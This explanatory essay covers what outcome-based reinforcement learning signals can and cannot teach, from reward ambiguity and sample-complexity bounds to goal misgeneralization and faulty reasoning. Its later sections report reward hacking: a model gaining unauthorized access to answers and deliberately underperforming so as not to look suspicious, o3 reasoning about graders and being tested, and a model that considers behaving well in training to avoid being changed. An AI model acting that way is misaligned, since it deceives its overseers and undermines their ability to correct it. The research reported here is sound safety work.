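The ambiguity matters if we want to know what the examiner values, even when it doesn't affect the optimal policy. Someone who inspected the "penalty and refund" rewards would conclude that the examiner dislikes the agent opening the right file. The "credit at the start" rewards suggest that the examiner cares mainly about finding that file. Both sets of rewards fit the scores of an examiner who cares only about the finished repair.

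These accounts assign different scores to unfinished work. If the agent stops after opening the right file, it has earned 0 under "credit at the end", 1 under "credit at the start" and −5 under "penalty and refund". The examiner could show which account is right by scoring the unfinished run, but end-of-episode scores cover only complete episodes. The difference would also affect behaviour in a new environment that let the agent stop early. There, an agent with the "credit at the start" rewards could open the right file, collect its full mark and leave the program broken.

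## How many end-of-episode scores does learning need?

An agent may need very few end-of-episode scores to find a good policy, even though no number of them can determine the rewards for single steps. In the repair tree, where one of the eight possible repairs passes, an agent that tries repairs in random order needs 4.5 attempts on average to find it. If its first attempt passes, it already has an optimal policy, although it hasn't seen scores for the other seven repairs and the step rewards still have at least six free dimensions.

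When scores vary by chance, the agent has to average them. After n episodes, an estimated pass rate near one half is typically off by about 0.5/√n. The agent needs several hundred episodes of each policy to tell a 55 percent pass rate from a 50 percent one, and four times as many to detect half that gap. Theorists therefore usually ask how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best, and their answers usually contain the factor 1/ε².

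### How much a mark can convey

A pass-or-fail mark carries the most information when neither result is a surprise. If an episode passes with probability p, its mark carries on average

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits,

where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. To pick out one of 1,024 equally likely objectives, an observer needs 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Dividing 10 by the information per mark gives the smallest number of episodes that could be enough:

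| Pass rate | Bits per mark | Fewest episodes for 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 22 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 124 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877 |

Ten episodes are enough to identify one objective among 1,024 candidates only if each episode rules out half of those remaining. If each episode would pass under only one candidate, as when someone guesses a password, the observer may need 1,023 episodes. A pass rate of 99 percent is as uninformative as one of 1 percent.

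Finding a good policy can require less information than finding the objective. If the 1,024 candidates share only four best policies, each best for a quarter of them, 2 bits are enough to choose the right policy.

Language models produce long episodes, so each score covers many tokens. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares learning from such scores with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token in pre-training supplies at most about 16 bits of information at first, and perhaps 3 once the model predicts well, while a pass-or-fail score on 10,000 tokens of reasoning supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord adds that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in ordinary text is of little use for any particular task.

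Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes a training run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers to each. The scores provide at most 320,000 bits of information, or 40 kilobytes. The company expected that a small trainable add-on with 3 million parameters could absorb all of it. In its experiments, training such add-ons worked as well as training all of the model's 8 billion parameters.

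### Learning from a fixed record

Offline learning uses a fixed record of past episodes, so it depends on how well that record covers what a good policy would do. Suppose an agent makes 20 two-way choices, and the state shows only which choice comes next. If a coin toss decided every choice in the record, each option at a given step appears in about half the episodes. A policy that always picks one of those options picks it twice as often as it appears in the record, so the coverage ratio for single steps is 2. But any exact sequence of 20 choices appears on average once in 1,048,576 episodes, so the ratio for whole episodes is over a million.

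*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that an amount of data set by the smaller ratio is enough for an agent to learn, even though outcome scores describe whole episodes. The method finds step rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded totals in one part of the record, then uses these estimates to fill in the missing rewards in a second part. The result can be passed to any offline algorithm designed for process rewards.

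They assume that the true step rewards belong to a known finite set of candidates and that totals lie between 0 and 1. If H is the number of steps, C the coverage ratio for single steps, M the number of candidates and n the number of episodes, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most of order

√(H³ · C · log M / n).

About H³ · C · log M / ε² episodes are therefore enough to estimate it to within ε. Nothing in this expression grows exponentially with H, so learning from outcome data takes as many episodes as learning from process data, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. In the simplest version of the algorithm, C has to account for every policy the algorithm might choose. In a more cautious version, which gives low estimates to policies with little data, C has to account only for the best policy.

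The result is surprising because fitted rewards like "penalty and refund" can match every total in the record while being wrong about single steps. Jia and colleagues use their change of trajectory measure lemma to rule out a new policy collecting an early error without the later one that cancels it. Under the lemma, if f is the error in an episode's total, the average of f² under the new policy is at most about H³C times its average in the record.

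The proof considers a state that appears often in the record. The state contains everything relevant about the past, so how an episode reached it is independent of how the episode continues. Given that state, the variance of the total error is therefore the variance of the error before it plus the variance of the error after it. If the total error is nearly always small, both variances must be small, so the error accumulated before the state is almost the same on every route to it. This accumulated error behaves like a potential, and later steps cancel it whichever policy the agent follows. States where this fails must be rare in the record, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often.

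Summing totals into one label has a cost, though a modest one. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, let each step's reward range from 0 to 1, so totals can be as high as H. With a constant coverage ratio, they prove that about H⁴/ε² episodes are both necessary and sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. The known lower bound for process rewards is H³/ε². (These powers of H aren't directly comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, who use a different scale.)

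A rough count explains the fourth power. Suppose each label is either 0 or H, with the correct average, so its typical error is of order H. To estimate the total to within ε, the agent must estimate each step to within about ε/H. Averaging n labels reduces the noise to about H/√n, which falls to ε/H when n is about H⁴/ε². The hard case in the proof is nearly as simple, with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in what happens next.

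An agent that can return to any step and play on from there can also turn outcome scores into step rewards by measuring how much each step changes the expected score. "Credit by chance of passing" does this for the repair tree. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding these changes, known as the advantages of whichever policy the agent uses to play on, always leads to an optimal policy. Rewarding the expected score itself can fail to produce one.

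For example, suppose first step A leads to a choice between scores of 1 and 0, while first step B leads to a score of 0.9 whatever the agent does next. Under random play, the expected score is 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. If the agent receives the expected score as a reward after each step, the best route through A earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and any route through B earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the agent chooses B even though A can lead to a higher final score. If the reward is instead the change in expected score, starting from the average of 0.7, the best route through A earns −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 and any route through B earns 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, so the agent chooses A.

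### Learning while exploring

An agent that collects its own episodes has no existing record to learn from, so it must decide what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this case in environments with too many states for the agent to learn about each one separately. The agent has sets of candidate reward functions and candidate value functions, which estimate the best total reward still achievable after each action. It sees one noisy score per episode, which on average equals the sum of the step rewards.

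The difficulty depends on the environment's coverability, C_cov, which is the lowest coverage ratio that a single distribution of data over states and actions can guarantee against every policy. With 20 two-way choices and a state that records only the step number, C_cov is 2. In the repair tree, for each of the eight final steps, some policy reaches it with certainty. The best distribution gives each of these steps an eighth of the data, so C_cov is 8.

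Chen and colleagues have the agent choose a reward function R and a value function f together, by maximizing

λ · (value of the starting state under f) − (inconsistency between f and R) − (squared error of R's totals against the scores).

The middle term is small if the value of each action is close to its reward plus the value of the best next action. The first term makes the agent optimistic. Among pairs that fit the scores about equally well, the agent favours the one under which it could do best. The agent then collects H new episodes. In the first, it follows the best policy under f for one step and then switches to a fixed reference policy. In the second, it switches after two steps, and so on.

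They prove that about C_cov · H³/ε² episodes, multiplied by a factor for the size of the candidate sets, are enough. The candidates must include the true reward and value functions and satisfy completeness, which means that computing values one step back from any candidate gives a function the agent can also represent.

Choosing R and f together is important because an agent that first fits a reward and then plans with it can get stuck. In their example, an episode has two steps, and only the choice between actions A and B at the second step matters:

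| Candidate | First step | Second step, A | Second step, B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Suppose the agent has only tried B. Both candidates fit its scores perfectly, and it may settle on the rival. It then calculates that B is better, takes B again and scores 0.39 as expected. It never takes A, so it never discovers its mistake and keeps losing 0.01 per episode, a small loss, however long it continues.

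An agent that chooses R and f together eventually finds that the true reward fits equally well and would allow a total of 0.40. It tries A, scores 0.40 and rules out the rival. The offline method of Jia and colleagues also fits the reward first, but their coverage condition requires that the record already contain A.

A simpler algorithm works if the environment adds no randomness. The reward for a step then equals the value of the action minus the value of the next state. An episode's total is the sum of these differences, so the agent can fit f directly to the scores, without a separate reward function or a completeness condition. In the repair tree, the best achievable score at the start is 1. An agent that opens the right file and then chooses the wrong function loses nothing at the first step and 1 at the second, so it scores 0. The proven bound for this algorithm has H⁴ instead of H³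 and uses a slightly different measure of coverability.

### A hint that cancels

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem that is easy with process rewards and practically impossible with outcome rewards. Imagine an agent that must point an antenna in a hidden direction, in a space with d dimensions. It first picks a direction from a long list, and its second action has no effect. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the hidden one, so c is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The expected rewards are

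- first step: (1 + c + bonus)/3, where the bonus is c − 2/3 if that is positive and 0 otherwise,
- second step: (1 − c)/3.

The directions on the list are far enough apart that c is at most 2/3 for every wrong one. Only the hidden direction itself earns a bonus:

| Angle from the hidden direction | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 90° | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
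| 60° | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 0° | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

With process rewards, the agent learns from every attempt how close it was. The second reward is a linear function of the hidden direction's d coordinates, so the agent can estimate them by regression. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about d²/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy, or about 4 million for d = 200 and ε = 0.1. With outcome rewards, the agent sees only a pass or a fail, and the probability of a pass is the episode's total reward. Every wrong direction has the same total, so the agent has to search a list that can contain exponentially many directions, about 4 × 10¹⁷ for d = 200.

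The difficulty comes from the terms in c, which add c/3 at the first step and subtract it at the second. This is potential shaping, with a potential of c/3 for the state between the steps. Without it, the best policy would be the same, but the agent would lose its only hint about where to look. Process rewards of 0 for the first step and the whole total for the second would help no more than the outcome score. So the theorem shows that process rewards can contain useful information that the totals lack, but they don't always.

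Earlier work avoided the problem by assuming that rewards have a simple form. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020), Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor assumed linear rewards, meaning that each step's reward is a weighted sum of known features. An episode's total is then the same weighted sum of the features added up over its steps. Apart from noise, d sufficiently varied episodes give d equations for the d unknown weights. In the antenna problem, both rewards are linear except for the bonus, which is the only part of the total that depends on the agent's choice when the linear terms cancel.

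### When only complete success counts

The antenna problem is hard because the agent can go to a huge number of places. Outcome scores can also be uninformative when an agent has only two options at each step. Ren and Xie consider an "all-success" goal, for which an episode scores 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With 20 two-way choices, a random episode scores 1 about once in a million attempts. Every other episode scores 0, whether it contains one mistake or twenty. The score for a random episode therefore carries only about 0.00002 bits of information. If the agent received a reliable score for every step, it could learn all 20 right choices from one episode.

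In the worst case, any offline method provably falls short of the best policy by at least ¼(1 − n · 2^(1−H)) on average, where n is the number of recorded episodes and H is the number of steps in each. With 20 steps, an agent needs at least 262,144 episodes to bring this shortfall down to 1/8. The bound holds even though the coverage ratio for single steps is at most 2 and the environment adds no randomness.

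This seems to contradict Jia and colleagues, who need only moderate coverage of single steps. But their result also requires the total to be a sum of step rewards. With a state that records only the step number, the all-success goal is not a sum, for the same reason that the two-step repair score wasn't. We can make it a sum by recording every earlier choice in the state, but this changes the coverage ratio:

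| Goal, with 20 two-way choices | What the state records | Is it a sum of step rewards? | Coverage ratio of coin-toss data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per right choice | Step number | Yes | 2 |
| Pass only if all are right | Step number | No | 2 |
| Pass only if all are right | All choices so far | Yes | 1,048,576 |

The last two rows describe the same task, so they must be equally hard. The positive results apply only when the state is described in a way that makes the goal a sum and keeps the coverage ratio small, and only the first row meets both conditions.

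The antenna problem fits the same pattern. Its total is a sum of step rewards, but each direction leads to a separate state that some policy reaches with certainty. Coverability is therefore at least the number of directions, so the bound of C_cov · H³/ε² is also exponential in d. The fast method for process rewards doesn't depend on coverability, because it uses the nearly linear form of the rewards to generalize from a few directions to the rest.

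Some goals that aren't sums of step rewards are still learnable. Ren and Xie give a sufficient condition that uses two coefficients. One measures how much of the difference between two sets of step rewards can disappear when a known rule combines each set into a score. The other measures how much can disappear when the agent works out values one step at a time. The number of episodes needed grows only polynomially if both coefficients are moderate, the goal is well behaved in certain other ways, and the record covers the best policy.

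For the all-success goal, the first coefficient is very large, because two sets of step rewards can give the same score to almost every episode. For ordinary sums, it is infinite if any two candidates differ only by potential shaping, because their totals are identical. But Ren and Xie's bound for ordinary sums doesn't involve this coefficient, because the agent can find a good policy without recovering the step rewards.

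### What a language model brings to the task

A language model's state is the whole text so far, so text generation belongs in the last row of the table. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps is then the same as coverage of whole episodes, so their result loses its advantage. Outcome training can still work if the model already produces right answers fairly often.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) quantifies this for a simplified language model that chooses each token using a linear score. Each prompt has one right answer, N tokens long, with k options for each token. If the model gives the right answer a probability of at least α before training, the number of end-of-episode scores it needs for that prompt grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If it starts by guessing at random, it may need about kᴺ. With a process reward that checks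 the text after every token, the worst case is about N · k, because the model can learn the tokens one at a time. For 12 tokens with 10 options each, that is about 120 scores instead of a trillion.

They prove that any algorithm needs exponentially many tries in the worst case, and that better pre-training on the same number of examples can't change this. They distinguish their result from that of Jia and colleagues, who count the episodes needed to learn a reward function. Even with an accurate reward function, an agent may have to try exponentially many texts before it finds one that scores well. The lucky repair agent was in the opposite position, since it had a good policy without having learned the reward function.

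*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain why outcome training works so well. Pre-training supplies far more information, but most of it concerns the exact wording of texts. Every pass or fail mark concerns success at the task. A few bits of information from these marks are enough if the model is already close to the desired behaviour, but they couldn't teach it a language from scratch. Developers therefore often train a model on examples of similar work first, so that a reasonable share of its attempts will pass. Raising the pass rate from 0.1 percent to 50 percent increases the information in each mark by a factor of almost 90.

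A model can learn from outcome rewards by changing very few of its parameters. In an experiment at Meta, described in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems but adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent with outcome rewards, but only to 83 percent when they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions. They suggest that imitation wastes capacity on details of the solutions that don't affect the answer. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because in another evaluation they cite, the same model scored 88 percent on these problems before any such training. On a harder set of competition problems, training 13 numbers raised the score from 30 to 54.5 percent, compared with 62.5 percent when all 7 billion could change.

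## Which intended goals does a pass-or-fail score leave undistinguished?

A model can reliably pass with a policy that isn't what the person who set the score wanted. Scores can distinguish two possible goals only if at least one scored episode should pass under one goal and fail under the other. Otherwise, neither an outside observer nor the model in training can tell from the scores alone which goal was intended, and scoring more episodes of the same kinds won't help.

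### Ten inputs and seven tests

Suppose an examiner wants a program that takes a whole number from 1 to 10 and prints "yes" for even numbers and "no" for odd ones. The programmer knows only that the specification assigns "yes" or "no" to each number, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible specifications. The examiner tests the numbers 1 to 7 and passes a program only if all seven outputs are right.

A pass shows that the program's outputs for 1 to 7 match the specification. Either output could still be right for each of 8, 9 and 10, so 2³ = 8 specifications remain. Further scores can't reduce this number, because any program would get the same score under all eight. If the eight are equally likely, the program that passed has a one in eight chance of being right on all ten numbers.

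A fail shows that at least one of the seven outputs is wrong, but not which. It rules out only the 8 specifications under which the program would have passed, and leaves 1,016. After 64 fails by programs that all differ from one another on the tested numbers, 512 remain. If the examiner instead reported how many tests each program passed, the programmer could change one output at a time and work out all seven from seven reports. That would be much faster, but the same 8 specifications would remain.

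A learner that sees mostly failures therefore learns little from each one, and some training methods learn nothing when every attempt at a problem fails. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, generates several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, none scores above average, so none is reinforced. In the ten-number task, if programs chose their outputs at random, every attempt would fail in about 94 percent of groups of eight.

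Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, ran into this problem when they trained small models on long chains of deduction. In one task, the model had to work out the price of a dish from statements about other dishes, or answer "Unknown" if a necessary statement was missing. Training with GRPO went poorly because failures dominated the early stages. Learning became stable when the researchers added a correct worked solution to every group of attempts, which provided a success to compare with the failures and information about the task that failing scores alone did not contain.

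The untested numbers are only one reason why a pass can mislead. The examiner may also care how a program finds its outputs, or a program may pass without producing the right outputs at all:

| Gap in the score | Example | Specifications left after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Untested situations | The program prints "no" for 8 | 8 |
| Unscored process | The program looks up its outputs in a table, but the examiner wanted it to divide by 2 | 8, each with any method |
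| Unintended ways to pass | The program rewrites the test script so that every test reports success | 1,024 |

If programs can rewrite the test script, a pass no longer depends on their outputs, so it doesn't rule out any specification.

### Situations that nobody tested

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrates the effect of a situation left untested in training. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level and is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent whose goal was the coin and an agent whose goal was the end of the level would have earned the same scores. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

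The agent often collected the coin anyway, so its score in the new levels was also misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. But a baseline agent, included to measure how often an agent would collect the coin in passing, got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it kept running to the right.

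Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes placed at random. The more often they moved the coin, the less often the agent ran past it to the end. On the levels where the coin had moved, the agent's score depended on which of the two goals was being rewarded.

However, a learner can pick up the wrong behaviour even if the scores do distinguish it from the right one. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of hints that were right varied between training runs, from 10 to 90 percent. They then tested the models on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. The models trained with hints that were right at least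 half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

In the run where half the hints were right, the reward penalized following the hint on half the training questions. But each question had four options, so a model that can't do the sum passes 25 percent of the time by guessing and 50 percent by following the hint. Until the model can do the arithmetic, it therefore gets higher rewards by following hints, even though correct arithmetic would get higher rewards than either method.

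Soubki and colleagues describe this with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as agreeing with the hint, and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Then

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint, and one step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the share that follow the hint rises from 50 to 60 percent. The equation holds whether or not the reward refers to the trait, which only needs to be more common among the answers that training reinforces. It doesn't explain why the two go together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of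 RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A score based only on the final answer cannot distinguish the goal "give the right answer" from the goal "give the right answer for sound reasons". In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, in some cases by rewarding correct final answers and in others by having it imitate human-written solutions. Human annotators then looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind correct answers.

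In the results below, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a separate reward model, trained to predict whether the final answer was right, helped choose one:

| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer rewards | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then final-answer rewards | 14.2% | 3.7% |
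| Rewards from the reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but faulty reasoning was nearly three times as common with final-answer rewards. In one solution, the model correctly multiplied six face masks a day by two days, but explained the step by writing that there are two days in a day. The estimates of faulty reasoning are rough. Annotators checked 200 correct answers per model. The 12.4 percent figure would fall to 2.1 percent if an error counted only when both annotators found it, and rise to 22.8 percent if one was enough.

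*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and compared reward models instead of training the solver. The best reward model, trained on 800,000 human labels of single steps, picked a solution with the right answer 78.2 percent of the time when choosing among many solutions to each problem. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers.

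These two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Labels for single steps worked best, followed by labels for whole solutions that took the reasoning into account, and then labels that came from checking the final answer. Final-answer checks seem to have been less useful because they passed some solutions with faulty reasoning and did not show where failed solutions went wrong.

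Recent work finds similar problems in models trained with outcome rewards. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested such a model on competition mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts succeeded. The success rate kept rising with more attempts when only the answer counted, but it was much lower and appeared to level off as N approached 64 when the reasoning also had to be right. *FAPO* (2025) finds that flawed solutions with right answers persist throughout training. They help at first, because the model can't yet produce sound solutions and the flawed ones still lead it towards right answers. Later they may hold it back, because the reward reinforces bad reasoning as strongly as good.

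A model may also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this in two ways in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. First, they cut the reasoning short at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the probability of its final answer hardly changed, the missing reasoning had made little difference. Second, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, with and without the original question. If the second model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

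Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each of 40 puzzles and other tasks, using only outcome rewards. The model's written reasoning became less important to its answer in 19 tasks and less sufficient for it in 17. For tasks where both measures ended up low, the researchers trained another copy to answer without any reasoning, and it did about as well. The model had learned to solve these tasks from the rewards, but its written reasoning did not show how it solved them.

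Whether this matters depends on what the examiner wants. Someone who only needs the integer may accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning, but a teacher who wants to show students how to solve the problem will not.

### Passing without doing the task

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) collect several recent cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

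In CoinRun, the training scores did not favour either goal. A successful hack is worse, because it passes when the intended goal would require a fail, so the scores favour the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which training that reinforced open reward hacking also made models misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. They interpret this as models learning to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

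If the grader rewards only what the developers want, a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves just like one that aims at the intended goal. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

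| Checkpoint from o3's training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The checkpoints are versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader, and did so much more consistently than the early one. A model that followed the leadership would instead have broken its promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty.

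The documents had to describe a disagreement because models tended to assume that different parties wanted the same thing. In preliminary tests, the documents gave only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that the party they were trying to please shared it. The change in their behaviour therefore did not show whom they were following.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks. They then used harmless choices of coding style to compare the original model with a version that someone else had trained to hack rewards. Reversing the grader's preference changed the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, and the hacking model's by 86. These results come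 from coding environments, and the researchers don't claim that a model would favour the grader to the same degree elsewhere.

### What models infer about their training

A model in training is in a similar position to the outsider who tried to infer the examiner's standard from Anna's, Ben's and Carla's marks. Some models now reason explicitly about this. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the reasoning o3 wrote during its capabilities training. Metagaming means reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model, beyond what the task itself mentions. It became more common as training went on, and the model considered a wider range of possibilities for what was being rewarded.

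Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During a part of o3's training that included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment test runs in which it remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low, so the model didn't need many successful hacks to start thinking about rewards. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase either, because metagaming also became more common in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

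Good behaviour after further training can be just as ambiguous. In a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, the late checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2 percent of runs and the released version of o3 in 0.7 percent. Metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent over the same period. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned to leave its thoughts about monitoring out of its written reasoning.

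In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training. They noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests. For example, the model reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the misbehaviour. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tests did not mention training. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of metagaming and attempts to please the grader during reinforcement learning.

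GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with a different goal could use the same reasoning and behave well during training to avoid being changed. As long as it behaved well, it would score the same as a model with the intended goal.

### What prior knowledge contributes

Learners often choose the intended goal despite this ambiguity. In the ten-number task, a programmer who has worked out that the first seven outputs are "no, yes, no, yes, no, yes, no" will probably guess that the examiner wants "yes" for even numbers. The guess is right, but the scores fit the other seven specifications equally well. The programmer guesses correctly because even numbers are a familiar idea, and someone who had never heard of them would have less reason to make that guess from the same scores.

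*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level. The agent then went for the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. The training levels ruled out "run to the end" as the whole goal, but they did not rule out "get the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise run to the end". The agent's own way of generalizing favoured the simpler goal of getting the coin wherever it is, which was the goal the designers wanted.

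Outcome rewards can also improve reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, two measures of reasoning, its sufficiency and how much the answer depended on it, rose reliably in the tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all 40 tasks, larger accuracy gains went with larger gains in sufficiency, but not clearly with gains in the answer's dependence on the reasoning.

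Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on labels based on the final answer, yet its predictions agreed with those labels only 77 percent of the time and with human labels for single steps 85 percent of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the solver, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent, even though neither model had been given human labels for single steps. They caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other tasks, bad conduct can raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

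These improvements don't show that the scores themselves specified good reasoning. In Uesato and colleagues' table, a model that had seen only five worked examples before training with final-answer rewards used faulty reasoning in 12.4 percent of its right answers. The figure was 3.7 percent for a model that had first imitated thousands of written solutions. Training rewarded both models for the same thing, so most of the difference probably came from what they had learned beforehand.

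Yu and colleagues also found that the tasks in which the model reasoned clearly before training tended to be those in which it reasoned clearly afterward. They then chose eight tasks where outcome training had left the reasoning almost irrelevant to the answer, and first trained the model on 64 solutions written by a stronger model, with the final answers removed. After that, the same outcome rewards made the reasoning more important to the answer and more sufficient for reaching it. Accuracy also rose to 50 percent or more, compared with about 30 percent without the examples.

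A model can also get the wrong goal from its prior knowledge. The CoinRun agent had no concept of a grader, so it couldn't aim to satisfy one. A language model may have extensive knowledge of graders, and Højmark and colleagues expect this knowledge to become more precise as models become more capable. "Do whatever the grader rewards" is then a possible goal for the model, and it fits every score the model has received.

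## What if the judge or chooser errs in unknown ways?

An observer who knows the pattern of a judge's errors can correct for them and even use them to estimate how much better one option is than another. But nobody has a full description of how people err. Someone who acts against their own interests may be forgetful, overconfident or misinformed, and the observer sees only what they did. Behaviour depends on both a person's objective and how they act on it, so an observer who knows neither has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

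In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the way a person turns a reward function into behavior a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function could have produced it.

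### One choice, four explanations

Consider again the driver who takes the coast road instead of the faster motorway. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for coast road | Reward for motorway | The driver, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Likes the coast road and acts rationally |
| Choose the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Dislikes the coast road and always does what is worst |
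| Take the coast road, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Choose the highest reward, but overlook the motorway | 0 | 1 | Wants to arrive sooner but doesn't know about the motorway |

The first three pairs are degenerate, because pairs like them can be constructed for any policy. The first gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The second reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, and the third puts the entire policy into the planner. The fourth is how we might explain a real driver's behaviour, but the choice is no evidence for it over the other three.

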